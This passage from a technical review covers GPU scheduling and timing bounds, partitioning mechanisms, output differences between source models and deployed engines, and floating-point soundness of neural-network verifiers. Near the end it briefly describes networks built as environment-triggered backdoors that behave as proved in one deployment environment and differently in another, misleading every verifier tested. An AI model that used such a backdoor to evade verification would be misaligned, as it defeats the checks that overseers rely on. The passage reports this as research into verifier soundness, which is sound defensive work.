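On the Xavier, *m* is 64. In one experiment, the first kernel had four blocks of four warps, which the GPU placed on four of the eight SMs. The second kernel had four blocks of five warps. An empty SM can hold twelve such blocks, and so can an SM already holding four warps, because it has room for 60 more. The GPU therefore placed all four new blocks on the SMs already in use, leaving the other four idle. When the second kernel's blocks had four warps each, the GPU used all eight SMs, because an empty SM can hold sixteen of these smaller blocks, while one that already has a block can hold only fifteen more.

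A programmer who increases the block size from 128 to 160 threads is unlikely to expect this effect. The rule also has exceptions. When the load on the SMs is uneven, the GPU sometimes places blocks to balance it. Sañudo Olmedo and colleagues derived a further rule for some of these cases but said they did not yet fully understand the algorithm.

### Why these gaps prevent a sound WCET bound

For simple processors, analysis tools can derive a sound WCET bound, which no run exceeds, from the machine code of a C program and a timing model of the chip. They look for the slowest path through the program and assume the worst about anything they can't determine, such as whether a value is in the cache. For a GPU, such a tool would also need the rules that determine which blocks run together and which other operations compete with them for memory. If those rules are secret, the analyst doesn't know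 what the worst case is. The analyst could add a large safety margin but couldn't show that it was large enough.

Some published timing bounds for GPUs have turned out to be wrong because they relied on incorrect assumptions about the scheduler. Bakita and Anderson examined a proof that assumed the GPU starts kernels in the order programs submit them. When ten jobs use ten streams but the GPU has only eight channels, the last two jobs have to wait, and the tenth can get the next free channel before the ninth. If the tenth job's kernel then occupies the whole GPU for 20 milliseconds, the ninth job may finish 20 milliseconds later than the proof allows.

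Another published method let urgent work interrupt other work on the GPU's arithmetic units. It relied on the TX2 managing computation and memory copies in a single list. The Xavier has a separate list for copies, so the interrupted program's copies can continue and slow down the urgent kernel.

Such interference can cause long delays. Sañudo Olmedo and colleagues found that a block could take up to ten times as long when a neighbouring SM ran a memory-intensive kernel. On the TX2, other programs' memory operations made a kernel take almost eight times as long. Results from one GPU don't necessarily apply to another. When Bakita and Anderson ran a graphics program alongside memory copies, the copies took about twice as long on an RTX 6000 Ada, but hardly any longer on the much older GTX 1080 Ti. They traced the difference to copy units that appear separate in software but share hardware.

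The simplest remedy is to let only one program use the GPU at a time. This avoids most of the scheduling problems, and Bakita and Anderson accept it as safe, but it wastes capacity because few programs can keep a whole GPU busy. The instruction timings are also still missing, and on a Jetson the CPU still competes with the GPU for memory.

Engineers often measure execution times instead. Martín, Flich and Hernández (2026) did this fairly carefully in *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems*. For each network, they looked for the highest rate at which every inference finished on time, and confirmed it with three batches of 1,000 inferences. If each inference had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being too slow, independently of the others, the probability that all 3,000 would finish on time would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. The test could therefore miss a problem that would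 make a 5G receiver with 2,000 time slots per second late twice a second on average.

More measurements would make such a miss less likely. But they cover only the conditions during the test, and nobody can deliberately create the worst conditions without knowing what they are. Rebuilding the engine can also change its kernels, and the old measurements don't apply to the new ones.

### Dividing a GPU between programs

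NVIDIA offers three mechanisms for running several programs on one GPU at the same time.

| | Multi-Process Service (MPS) | Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) | Green contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Software combines the work of several programs so that it can run together | Hardware divides the GPU into separate parts | Software restricts work to a chosen set of SMs |
| Smallest share | A percentage of the GPU's threads | One of seven parts on an A100 | 4 SMs on a Jetson Orin, 8 on GPUs from the Hopper generation onwards |
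| Memory bandwidth | Shared | Divided | Shared |
| Availability | Most current GPUs | A few models, such as the A100 and H100 | CUDA 12.4 and later |

Martín and colleagues tested how well these mechanisms protect one program from another. They ran the same image-recognition network in two processes. The first stayed at the highest rate it had reached when running alone, while the second gradually increased its rate. They counted how often the first process missed its deadlines.

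On an A100, a data-centre GPU, MIG kept these misses close to zero for medium-sized networks. Its isolation was incomplete for large networks, which had some misses when the second process worked at a high rate. MPS performed much better than ordinary sharing for large networks, mainly because the GPU spent less time switching between processes. Small networks hardly disturbed each other under any arrangement.

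MIG also had easier deadlines. With MIG, the researchers gave each process three of the GPU's seven parts and set its deadline according to its speed on that share. ConvNeXt Base, a medium-sized network, processed 54 images per second with MIG and 61 on the whole GPU, so its deadline was about 18.5 milliseconds with MIG and 16.4 with MPS. The results show how well each process kept its own pace, but they don't show that MIG would have met the MPS deadlines.

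The Jetson Orin Nano, a small embedded computer, does not support MIG, so the team tried using green contexts to give each process four of the GPU's eight SMs. The first process still missed many deadlines. With both halves busy, the computer came close to its 20-watt power limit and at times cut the GPU's clock speed by almost half. Separating the SMs could not prevent this, because both processes depended on the same clock.

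The team then moved to the larger Orin AGX, kept four SMs per process and fixed the clock at the Nano's maximum speed. Green contexts now worked almost as well as MIG had on the A100. The researchers attribute the improvement to the higher power limit, although the AGX also has more memory bandwidth, which would reduce interference too. They still consider the lack of memory isolation a limitation for safety-critical use.

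*Hardware Compute Partitioning on NVIDIA GPUs* (Bakita and Anderson, 2023) presents a library that can divide the SMs of any NVIDIA GPU since 2013. *Hardware Compute Partitioning on NVIDIA GPUs for Composable Systems* (Bakita and Anderson, 2025) describes their later tool, nvtaskset, which needs no changes to programs or drivers. Bakita and Anderson report that nvtaskset enforces the division more strictly than MPS or MIG and allows smaller shares.

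Dividing the memory bandwidth is harder. A GPU's memory has several channels that work in parallel, and a formula in the hardware assigns each address to one of them. NVIDIA doesn't publish this formula. An earlier project had worked it out for the GTX 1080 by assuming that it used only exclusive-or operations on the address bits. Such a formula produces a fixed number of bits, so the number of channels has to be a power of two. That fits the GTX 1080, which has eight channels, but not the RTX A2000, which has six. Zhang and colleagues therefore measured which addresses interfered with each other and trained a neural network to predict the channels. They could then store the data of different programs in different channels. This reduces interference in practice, but a safety case would have to justify relying on a learned approximation of an unpublished formula.

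### Checking the clock from outside

Most timing studies use timestamps from the same computer that runs the network, so heavy load could affect both the network and the timestamps. Swami and Chougule (2026), in *Architecture Dependent Temporal Observability Under Deployment Interference in Edge Inference Systems*, therefore added an external measurement. Their program turned on an electrical signal at one of the Orin Nano's pins before each inference and turned it off afterwards. A separate logic analyser sampled the signal ten million times per second.

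The tests ran MobileNetV2, a small image-recognition network, with TensorRT on the GPU and with ONNX Runtime on the CPU. In 35 runs of 100 inferences each, the internal and external times agreed to within the analyser's resolution. With TensorRT, the average inference took 1.23 milliseconds, and the slowest of 500 took 3.9. When another program put light pressure on memory, the average rose to 1.47 milliseconds, and the slowest of 2,000 took 6.8. The larger sample may explain part of the increase in the maximum, but either way, 3.9 milliseconds was not the upper limit.

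ONNX Runtime took about 171 milliseconds on average, and its times varied widely. But under memory pressure, one of its five runs settled at around 198 milliseconds with very little variation. This change was hard to see in the average over all five runs, which rose by less than 4%. Someone who saw only the unusual run might have concluded that the system was slow but very predictable.

In three TensorRT runs, another program kept writing large amounts of data to storage. The software recorded all 100 inferences in every run and reported nothing unusual. But the analyser captured the starting signal and no inferences in the first run, about 60 inferences in the second, and nothing in the third.

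Swami and Chougule conclude from this only that timing measurements can fail under load and that the software may not detect the failure. They do not claim that TensorRT is unsafe or that software clocks are generally unreliable. They tested one network on one computer, and three runs are too few to estimate how often such failures occur. They also don't know the cause, which in the third run may have been a fault in the computer that stored the analyser's data rather than in the Jetson. The missing signals therefore show only that the external instrument could no longer confirm the times in the software's log, not that those times were wrong.

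### What analysis of the machine code can recover

The GPU executes SASS, so examining it can resolve questions that PTX leaves open. *WARPGUARD* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examined 77 GPU binaries with NVIDIA's disassembler and related tools. Its aim was to stop attackers from diverting a running kernel to the wrong instructions, so it focused on places where a program can jump from one part of its code to another, and classified 51,621 of them.

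Most jumps have a fixed destination, which the disassembly shows directly. Indirect jumps are harder, because the program reads the destination from a register or from memory while it runs. Santos-Grueiro recovered a set of permitted destinations in 154 cases, but in 15 others the binary did not contain enough evidence. In 45 of the 154, the set contained more than one destination, so the analysis could not establish which one a given run would use.

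The work also shows why source code is a poor guide to the final program. An engineer has to look at the SASS to find out whether a function call in the source still exists and, if it does, whether the compiler put the return address in a register or in memory.

For a neural network, disassembly could answer some of the questions about rounding. An engineer could see whether a convolution kernel uses fused multiply-add instructions and in what order each thread adds its products. But if the kernel uses the GPU's matrix units, a single instruction performs many multiplications and additions, and the disassembly does not show how the hardware rounds them internally.

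Disassembly also can't restore the connection to the source model. A weight is a number that the kernel reads from an address, and nothing in the instructions links it to a particular layer. The engineer would need build records, such as those from TensorRT's inspector, to make that link. Customers would need permission to disassemble the code, because NVIDIA's TensorRT licence prohibits it.

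## How far can the executable depart from the source model?

An engineer who cannot tell why a builder chose a particular kernel can still run the finished engine and compare its output with the source model's. For a classification network, the simplest measure is the number of *flips*, inputs for which the two programs return different classes. Rounding in 32-bit arithmetic hardly ever causes a flip, while an unsuitable 8-bit conversion can flip most inputs.

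### An early audit of TensorRT

In *Demystifying TensorRT*, Shafi, Rai and colleagues (2021) took several image networks and built three engines from each on each of two NVIDIA boards, the Jetson Xavier NX and the larger Xavier AGX. They ran the engines on the same images and compared 60,000 predictions. Most pairs of engines disagreed on roughly 0.1% to 0.8% of them. On the AGX, any two of the three engines for ResNet-18, a small image classifier, disagreed on 183 to 243 images. With VGG-16, an older and larger network, two engines agreed on every image, and both differed from the third on 269. This pattern would arise if the builder happened to choose the same kernels for the two matching engines.

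The rate is probably higher than it would be for ordinary photographs. The 60,000 figure matches the size of the team's noisy test set (100 classes, 20 images each, 15 kinds of noise at 2 strengths). With the stronger noise, even the optimised networks misclassified 86% to 90% of the images. A classifier with such a high error rate makes many close decisions, which tiny numerical differences can flip.

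The engines also differed in speed. Three builds of Inception-v4 on the AGX called one convolution kernel 9, 8 and 6 times, and averaged about 63, 74 and 68 milliseconds per image, respectively. A profiling tool inflated these times, but it ran in all three cases. A developer who tested the first engine but shipped the second would have underestimated its average time by about 15%.

The audit's accuracy comparison is less convincing. ResNet-18 misclassified 55.18% of clean photographs before optimisation and only about 36% afterwards. Shafi and colleagues suggest that the original networks were fitted too closely to their training images and that coarser weights reduced the problem. But for the error to fall by 19 percentage points, at least 19% of the decisions must change, and their own engines, which rounded differently from one another, disagreed on less than 1%. Fusion and 16-bit rounding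 have far too little effect to explain such an improvement. The unoptimised network more likely ran under different conditions, for example with pixel values scaled in a way it wasn't trained for.

### What the later audit adds

The group's next study, *Repercussions of Using DNN Compilers on Edge GPUs* by Shafi, Pandit and colleagues, supports this suspicion. ResNet-18's accuracy was 71.96% both before and after TensorRT optimised it. For the other networks, TensorRT changed the accuracy by less than 0.1 points.

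The study's main table of mismatches between 16-bit TensorRT engines repeats the counts from 2021, with Inception-v4 relabelled as Inception-v3, so it does not count as a second measurement. The researchers also ran new tests. They found no disagreements when they compared the five highest-scoring classes instead of only the top one. In the ResNet-18 cases where the engines disagreed on the top class, their probabilities differed by only 0.001 to 0.007. When the researchers saved the kernel choices from one build and reused them in the next, all mismatches disappeared and the engines ran at nearly the same speed. This is good evidence that the choice of kernels had caused the variation in both predictions and speed.

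Shafi and colleagues also tested AutoTVM and AutoScheduler, two tuners for TVM. Three builds of the same network differed in speed but made the same prediction for every image. They attribute this to a check during tuning. TVM compares each candidate kernel's output with a reference and rejects the kernel if the relative difference exceeds 0.1%. This check can't fully explain the result, because two kernels within the tolerance can still round differently and change a close prediction.

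Builds that agree with each other can still differ from the source model. The TVM versions were 1.5 to 3 percentage points less accurate than the originals, so they must have changed at least that share of the decisions, apparently in the same way each time. TensorRT's engines varied from build to build, but their accuracy was much closer to the original.

The study's finding that TVM's engines ran many times faster than TensorRT's is unreliable. The reported time for VGG-16 with AutoScheduler on the AGX is 0.228 milliseconds per image. But VGG-16 needs about 15 billion multiplications per image, and the board's GPU can do fewer than 6 trillion per second, so each image should take at least about 2.5 milliseconds. Perhaps the timer stopped before the GPU had finished.

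### Rounding and reduced precision in current tools

*One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (Rane, 2026) reports a broader test with recent software. Rane converted four image classifiers and a text classifier with TensorRT 10.16, ONNX Runtime and two tools mainly for phones (PyTorch's ExecuTorch and Google's LiteRT), then compared every decision with PyTorch's on 7,854 photographs and 1,938 sentences.

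All 34 conversions in strict 32-bit arithmetic reproduced every decision. For an image network, the flip rate on similar photographs is therefore below 0.04%, with 95% confidence. The table gives the flip rates for TensorRT at each precision. DeiT is a small transformer, and the other three are convolutional networks.

| TensorRT setting | MobileNetV3 | EfficientNet-B0 | ResNet-50 | DeiT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
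| Strict 32-bit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Default 32-bit, with TF32 allowed | 0.11% | 0.04% | 0.01% | 0.06% |
| 16-bit | 0.33% | 0.25% | 0.13% | 0.14% |
| 8-bit integers | 73% | 98% | 8.1% | Conversion failed |

Since TensorRT allows TF32 by default, a developer who asks for a 32-bit engine and leaves the other settings alone may already get a few flipped predictions. The 16-bit results are consistent with the lower end of the range Shafi and colleagues reported. If two ResNet-50 engines each differ from the source model on 0.13% of images, they can disagree with each other on at most 0.26%.

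The 32-bit results are harder to reconcile, because the later Shafi audit still found between 85 and 347 mismatches for almost every pair of 32-bit engines. The audit's images may have been more ambiguous than Rane's, or some of the older engines may have used lower precision internally. Rane's test does not resolve the discrepancy, because he compared conversions with the source model and did not rebuild the same 32-bit engine several times.

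The converter chooses the scales for 8-bit integers by running the network on sample inputs, a step known as calibration. Rane followed each tool's documented recipe, with 256 calibration images. On MobileNetV3 and EfficientNet, all the 8-bit recipes lost accuracy, by between 3 and 84 percentage points. Developers would notice most of these failures in any accuracy test, and could probably avoid many with a better recipe. The conversions that kept their accuracy are more troublesome, because they pass such a test.

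### What equal accuracy can conceal

When Rane converted ResNet-50 to 8-bit integers with ONNX Runtime, accuracy fell by only 0.15 percentage points, but the decision changed for 320 of the 7,854 photographs (4.07%). The converted network misclassified 114 photographs that the original had classified correctly, and correctly classified 102 that the original had misclassified. For the other 104, both networks were wrong but gave different answers.

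If a conversion makes *a* correct decisions wrong and *b* wrong decisions correct among *n* inputs, accuracy changes by (b − a)/n, while at least (a + b)/n of the decisions change. Here the accuracy change is (102 − 114)/7,854, or −0.15%. If both numbers had been 1,000, accuracy would have stayed the same even though at least 2,000 decisions changed.

Most of these flips occurred where the source model's decision was close. In one example, the PyTorch version of ResNet-50 gave a photograph a probability of 0.14 for golden retriever and 0.12 for cocker spaniel, while LiteRT's 8-bit version gave 0.12 and 0.16. Rane calls the difference between the two highest probabilities the *margin*. For the ResNet-50 conversions, a randomly chosen flipped photograph had a smaller margin in the source model than a randomly chosen unflipped one in 90% to 97% of cases. This relationship was much weaker for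 most of the conversions that ruined the network's accuracy, because they also changed decisions that had large margins in the source model.

Calibration alone can change a model's output. Two ONNX Runtime builds of ResNet-50, calibrated on different sets of 256 images, disagreed on 3.44% of the photographs. A company that repeats the calibration for an update could therefore change about one decision in thirty without changing the trained weights.

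The choice of engine hardly matters for a program that sorts holiday photographs. But Shafi and colleagues give the example of a traffic camera that reads number plates, where that choice could determine which driver gets a fine. A good average result over thousands of vehicles would not help a driver who was fined by mistake.

Small differences can also accumulate when each output affects the next input, as in robot control. *When Faster VLA Deployment Changes Closed-Loop Behavior* (2026) compares two versions of SmolVLA, a network that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. On one set of ten tasks, the PyTorch version succeeded in 73.3% of 300 attempts and the ONNX version in 74.0%. On another set, the rates were 56.7% and 33.0%. The standard error of that 23.7-point difference is about 4 points, so chance is not a plausible explanation. But the experiment did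 not isolate the cause, which may lie in the software around the network instead of the exported file. An earlier version of that software produced individual outputs very similar to PyTorch's (cosine similarity of about 0.98, where 1 means the same direction), yet the robot failed every attempt.

### Faulty exports to ONNX

An export can go wrong because PyTorch and ONNX have different sets of operators. For example, PyTorch's `max` can return both the largest value in each row and its position, which the exporter has to express with two ONNX operators, one for each. Somebody has to write such a translation for every PyTorch operation, including all its options and special cases.

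In *Interoperability in Deep Learning* (2023), Jajal, Kocinare and colleagues examined 200 resolved problem reports, half from PyTorch's ONNX exporter and half from TensorFlow's. In 33% of the failures, the converted model did not compute what the original did. About 75% of the defects were in the step that translates individual operators. The team also surveyed 92 engineers. Of the 54 who answered the question about ONNX problems, 32 said they commonly had some, and 19 of those mentioned differences between the original and converted models.

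The 33% is a share of reported failures, so it doesn't measure how often exports go wrong. It may also understate the proportion of silent errors, because users who don't compare outputs can miss them. Jajal and colleagues cite an earlier study that measured how often conversions between frameworks failed (10 of 36), but it covered only a few networks and included conversions that a TensorRT user would never need.

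Both studies predate PyTorch's current exporter. Rane's more recent results are much better, with no flips in 34 strict conversions. He encountered five converter defects, but all eventually produced an error message. In two cases the export seemed to succeed, and the error appeared only when the runtime loaded the file. However, he chose five popular networks, which the tools' developers have probably tested. Jajal and colleagues found that faulty conversions were associated with unusual models, so a company with its own network design may not do as well.

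### Compiler bugs

A compiler can also introduce errors into a correctly exported model. The best recent figures are for `torch.compile`, which runs PyTorch's own compiler. *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (2026) covers 296 high-priority problem reports about PyTorch from April 2024 to April 2025. Of these, 138 (47%) concerned `torch.compile`, and wrong outputs were the second most common symptom among them. In an older study of deep-learning compilers, 151 of 575 bugs (26%) led to wrong outputs. One bug in `torch.compile` prevented the training of the language model OLMo from converging.

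Researchers also look for bugs that nobody has reported yet. In *fuzzing*, a program generates many test cases, here small artificial networks, and checks whether the compiler handles them correctly. *Pattern-Guided Graph Synthesis for Suppressing Known Defects in DL Compiler Fuzzing* (2026) describes a fuzzer that avoids patterns that trigger known bugs. It found 25 new bugs: 8 in TVM, 11 in PyTorch and 6 in ONNX Runtime. Fifteen caused crashes, and the other ten silently produced wrong results. Maintainers have fixed or acknowledged 19 of the 25.

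One of the PyTorch examples has only three operations. It applies a softmax, which turns a list of scores into probabilities, then adds up the probabilities and rounds the sum down to a whole number. Mathematically the sum is always 1, so the compiler replaces it with the constant 1. But in floating-point arithmetic the sum can come out as 0.9999999, which rounds down to 0. The compiled program then returns 1, the mathematically correct answer, while the source model returns 0 when PyTorch runs it. Such cases make it hard to distinguish clearly between rounding differences and bugs.

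Errors can also occur before any optimisation. *Demystifying Deep Learning Compiler Frontend Bugs* (2026) analyses 123 bugs in compiler front ends, the parts that read the source model. It also reports 23 further bugs in later releases, 15 of which the developers have confirmed.

These studies count bugs, but nobody knows how many compilations were correct, so the counts don't give the probability that a particular compilation is wrong. TensorRT's users cannot inspect its optimiser for similar errors, and the lack of published bug counts doesn't show that TensorRT has fewer.

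### Why a server can answer the same prompt differently

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If a server always picks the most probable token, a setting known as temperature 0, the same prompt should always give the same answer, but it often doesn't. Many people blamed this on the GPU's parallel threads, which may finish, and so add numbers, in a different order each time.

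Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) shows that this explanation is mostly wrong. The kernels that language models normally use for inference add numbers in a fixed order and return identical results if the whole batch is identical. But the order can depend on the batch size, which depends on how many other people are using the server.

Suppose a kernel adds up each row of a table. It can give each row to one of the GPU's multiprocessors, but if the table has only a few rows, most of the multiprocessors would be idle. A fast kernel therefore splits each row in that case, adds up the parts separately and combines the results. Splitting a row changes the order of the additions, which can change the rounded sum, as in the earlier example with 2048 and two ones. Real kernels usually accumulate sums in higher precision than in that example, so the differences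 are much smaller.

In a language model, one changed token can alter everything that follows. Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B, a large open model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

The same effect can change a model's answer even when a question has only one right answer. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested two models on 1,319 school mathematics problems at three levels of server load. With SGLang, a widely used open-source server, the text changed on 790 problems for Qwen3-30B and 484 for Llama-3.1-70B, and the final answer changed on 33 and 16, respectively. Accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0% for Qwen3-30B and between 94.6% and 94.9% for Llama-3.1-70B.

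### Batch-invariant kernels and their cost

A *batch-invariant* kernel returns the same result for an input whatever else is in the batch. The simplest way to achieve this is to split sums the same way for every batch size. Attention, the operation that combines information from all earlier tokens, needs more care because its sums grow with the text. Thinking Machines Lab fixes the size of the parts rather than their number. It divides 1,000 earlier tokens into three parts of 256 and one of 232, instead of four parts of 250, so the boundaries stay in the same places however much work the server does at once. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

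The fixed method is often not the fastest one. In Thinking Machines Lab's test, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the normal version of vLLM, another open-source server, and 42 seconds with the improved batch-invariant kernels. SGLang's developers then built a deterministic mode from the same idea. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that the mode was 34% slower on average with the two fastest attention libraries, and recommends it mainly for debugging and reproducible experiments.

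*LLM-42* (2026) raises a further objection. If a single request in a batch needs a reproducible answer, the entire batch, including other users' requests, has to go through the slower kernels. In the paper's test, this reduced throughput by 56%. LLM-42 instead generates tokens with the fast kernels, checks them with a fixed order of additions, and rolls back if they don't match.

Other researchers keep the fast kernels but control the conditions under which they run. *CoRun* (2026) and *BlockLock* (2026) both fix the shape of the batch, which *CoRun* does by adding dummy entries. Xin and colleagues observed that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, but that this invariance is lost when the server switches between kernels as the load changes. Their system, Detent, finds the few values that affect which kernel runs and fixes them before the server starts.

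| Method | Time compared with normal serving | Models tested |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab's kernels in vLLM | 1.6 times | 8 billion parameters, one GPU |
| SGLang's deterministic mode, as measured by LMSYS | 1.34 times on average | 8 billion, one GPU |
| Deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM, as measured by Xin and colleagues | 1.67 to 10.3 times | 30 and 70 billion, four GPUs |
| BlockLock | 1.05 to 1.07 times | 8 and 14 billion |
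| Detent | 1.04 to 1.17 times | 30 and 70 billion, four GPUs |

The two results for SGLang are less contradictory than they look. When Xin and colleagues tested an 8-billion-parameter model on one GPU, SGLang's deterministic mode was 39% to 49% slower, which is close to LMSYS's figure. The largest delays come from larger models under heavy load, when requests arrive faster than the slowed server can process them, so the queue keeps growing. The low figures for Detent and BlockLock come from their own developers, and Detent loses much of its advantage if the traffic differs from what it was tuned for. In the worst case, a workload of long documents took about four times as long with settings meant for short chats.

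Batch invariance doesn't make a server faithful to the source model. Xin and colleagues guarantee identical output only for the same GPUs, software version and settings. SGLang's deterministic mode and Detent can produce different texts for the same prompt, although each reproduces its own text exactly.

### Finding departures by differential testing

Engineers usually find departures by *differential testing*, which means running the same inputs through two versions of a program and comparing the results. They don't need to know the right answers, so they can use any inputs, including artificial ones. They also don't need to see inside the engine, so the method is suitable for closed runtimes.

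If a conversion flips 0.5% of decisions, a test with 200 random inputs has about a 37% chance (0.995²⁰⁰) of missing the problem. Rane instead selected the 200 inputs with the smallest margins in the source model, before he converted anything. LiteRT's 8-bit version of ResNet-50 changed the decision on 51 of these, compared with 10 of 200 random images. The low-margin set exposed all 46 conversions in his study that flipped at least 0.5% of decisions, and it raised no false alarms on the strict 32-bit ones. The test takes almost no compute, so developers could repeat it after each build.

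Exact agreement can also suggest that a requested conversion did not happen. In the SmolVLA study, the researchers requested one ONNX file in 16-bit format and one in 8-bit format. On 200 random inputs, the two files' outputs were identical to the last recorded digit. Real 8-bit rounding would almost certainly have changed at least one digit, so the files may well have contained the same arithmetic despite their labels. The researchers rightly do not treat the result as evidence that 8-bit conversion is harmless.

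Finding a departure is easier than finding its cause. Rane took photographs whose predicted labels had changed in ONNX Runtime's 8-bit networks, and returned one type of operation at a time to 32-bit arithmetic. The most that any single type repaired was 61% of the changed labels, in ResNet-50, but repeating that network's calibration with other images repaired 41%. Much of the error was therefore spread over the whole network, and there was no faulty layer to replace.

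Differential testing can also miss errors. PyTorch and ONNX Runtime can both call NVIDIA's cuDNN library, so if a cuDNN kernel is wrong, both may give the same wrong answer. Inputs with small margins reveal rounding errors well, but they are no more likely than others to trigger a bug that depends on, for example, an unusual image size. Even a million random inputs without a flip show only, with 95% confidence, that the flip rate for such inputs is below about 3 in a million.

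## Does a proof about the source model hold for the deployed program?

Engineers cannot test every input. A *neural-network verifier* is a program that tries to prove that a property holds for every input in a region. Researchers most often study *robustness*, which means that every input within a distance *r* of a given input gets the same predicted class. For a photograph, *r* could limit how much lighter or darker each pixel may become. Verifiers normally analyse the source model, and most treat its arithmetic as exact.

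### A proof for one neuron

Consider a network with a single neuron that computes

y = 30x₁ − 40x₂ + 1

and chooses class A if *y* is positive and class B otherwise. For x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.2, *y* is 8 and the class is A. Now let each input change by up to r = 0.1, so that x₁ lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.3. The smallest possible *y* is 12 − 12 + 1 = 1, and the largest is 18 − 4 + 1 = 15. Since every value in this interval is positive, no permitted change can produce class B.

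In a larger network, the verifier passes such intervals from layer to layer, and they tend to become wider than necessary. If two neurons always return the same number between 0 and 1 and a third subtracts one from the other, the result is always 0, but the intervals alone allow anything from −1 to 1. An *incomplete* verifier allows this imprecision and sometimes fails to prove a true property. A *complete* verifier is designed to find either a proof or a counterexample, given enough time. According to Tsao and Talbot's *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, most leading verifiers bound the neurons layer by layer and then use branch and bound, which splits a hard problem into easier ones. The best can check robustness in networks with more than a million neurons.

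If the neuron's last term is 0.04 instead of 1, the smallest *y* is 0.04 and the proof still succeeds. But an executable that rounds every result to three significant decimal digits may first compute 12 + 0.04 = 12.04 at the worst point and round it to 12.0. It then subtracts 12, gets 0 and returns class B. An executable that subtracts the two products first gets 0.04 and returns class A.

The proof is correct for the source model, but its conclusion is false for one of the two executables because class A's margin of 0.04 is smaller than the possible rounding error, up to 0.05 for numbers between 10 and 100. Real 32-bit arithmetic keeps about seven digits, so the margin would have to be much smaller for this to happen, though real networks also perform millions of additions, and their rounding errors can accumulate.

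### An early demonstration

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) produced such failures with real verifiers. They trained two small image classifiers, one on handwritten digits (MNIST) and one on small colour photographs (CIFAR-10), each with two convolutional and two fully connected layers. The main verifier they tested, MIPVerify, is complete in theory and turns the robustness question into an optimisation problem. They ran the networks with five implementations of convolution available in PyTorch, two for CPUs and three for NVIDIA GPUs.

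They darkened test images until MIPVerify could only just prove them robust. They then searched within the permitted distance of each darkened image for another image that the implementation being tested would assign to a different class. The search succeeded in 82 of 320 cases (32 images for each of two networks, tested on five implementations), so in those 82 cases the property MIPVerify had proved was false for the program that ran.

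Winograd, a fast convolution method from cuDNN, accounted for 32 of the 82 failures. It has larger rounding errors than the other four implementations. Whether a proof held therefore depended partly on the choice of convolution implementation, which the source model doesn't specify.

The 82 cases don't give a failure rate for ordinary images, because Jia and Rinard looked for images at the edge of what MIPVerify could prove. They also tested CROWN, an incomplete verifier. It proved 29 of the 32 original digit images robust but none of the darkened ones, so its loose bounds kept it from making these errors. To get a false result from CROWN, they had to build a special network. CROWN merged some of this network's layers before analysing it, which changed the rounding, much as layer fusion does in a runtime.

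### Theoretical and practical soundness

A verifier is *sound* if it never proves a false statement. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, distinguish two kinds of soundness. A verifier is *theoretically sound* if its bounds contain the exact output of the source model, even though the verifier itself computes with rounded numbers. It is *practically sound* if its bounds contain whatever the deployed arithmetic returns. They argue that the leading verifiers are at best theoretically sound, and they prove that interval methods and their variants are not practically sound.

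Interval methods account for their own rounding by rounding the lower bound down and the upper bound up. This covers rounding errors in the verifier but not in the executable. In the earlier example, 2048, 1 and 1 are summed in 16-bit arithmetic. A verifier that adds the two ones first never needs to round, so both its bounds are 2050. These bounds are theoretically sound, because the exact sum is 2050. An executable that starts with 2048 returns 2048, which is outside the bounds. If the network chose class A for sums above 2049 and class B otherwise, the verifier would have proved A while the executable returned B.

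The bounds would have contained 2048 if the verifier had added the numbers in the same order and precision as the executable. But it would need to be given both the order and the precision. It can't try every order, because there are more than 34 million ways to add just ten numbers two at a time, and one output of the 3 × 3 filter described earlier is a sum of 288 products. Szász and colleagues argue that practical soundness takes far more computation than theoretical soundness.

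Researchers have tested several well-known verifiers on networks built to react to the deployment environment, for example the order or precision of the additions. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, describes these as backdoors triggered by the environment instead of by an input. Such a network can behave as proved in one environment and differently in another. The researchers could mislead every verifier they tested. One such network is enough to refute a claim of practical soundness, but networks built for this purpose are weak evidence of how often proofs fail for normal ones.

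Murray tested an existing *certifier*, a fast incomplete verifier. It had a machine-checked proof of its own correctness and used exact fractions for its calculations. He found false results on three normally trained networks, but only for values of *r* between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. His search of the test images found none at the values researchers normally use for these networks (0.141 to 0.3).

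He then changed the digit classifier's weights so that its rounding errors grew about a million times, while its exact outputs hardly changed. Its accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. The certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images as robust, and at least 24 of these certifications were false. A similarly altered network for CIFAR-10 had at least 370 false certifications, or 7.9% of those issued. Rounding was harmless at practical distances in the normal networks, but a verifier that assumes exact arithmetic can't distinguish them from the altered ones.

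### Adding a bound on rounding error

The most direct remedy is to require a larger margin. The certifier that Murray tested uses a *Lipschitz constant* L, a limit on how fast the margin can change as the input changes. If the margin *m* is greater than L × r, it cannot fall to zero within distance *r*. Murray adds an allowance *E* for rounding errors, both at the given input and at every other input within *r*:

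m > L × r + E.

For example, if L = 2 and r = 0.1, the margin must exceed 0.2 in exact arithmetic. If *E* is 0.03, it must exceed 0.23.

The size of *E* depends heavily on the number format. A standard result in numerical analysis is that the error of a sum of *n* products is at most nu/(1 − nu) times the sum of the products' absolute values, where *u* is the largest relative error of a single rounding. This holds for any order of addition if every number stays within the format's normal range. In 32-bit arithmetic, *u* is 2⁻²⁴, and the limit for 288 products is about 0.0017%. In 16-bit arithmetic, *u* is 2⁻¹¹ and the limit is about 16%, which makes a proof difficult after several layers.

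The table shows the share of test inputs that Murray's method could certify in 32-bit arithmetic. For the last column, he also ran each network in 64-bit arithmetic to get a tighter bound on its rounding errors. HIGGS is a particle-physics dataset.

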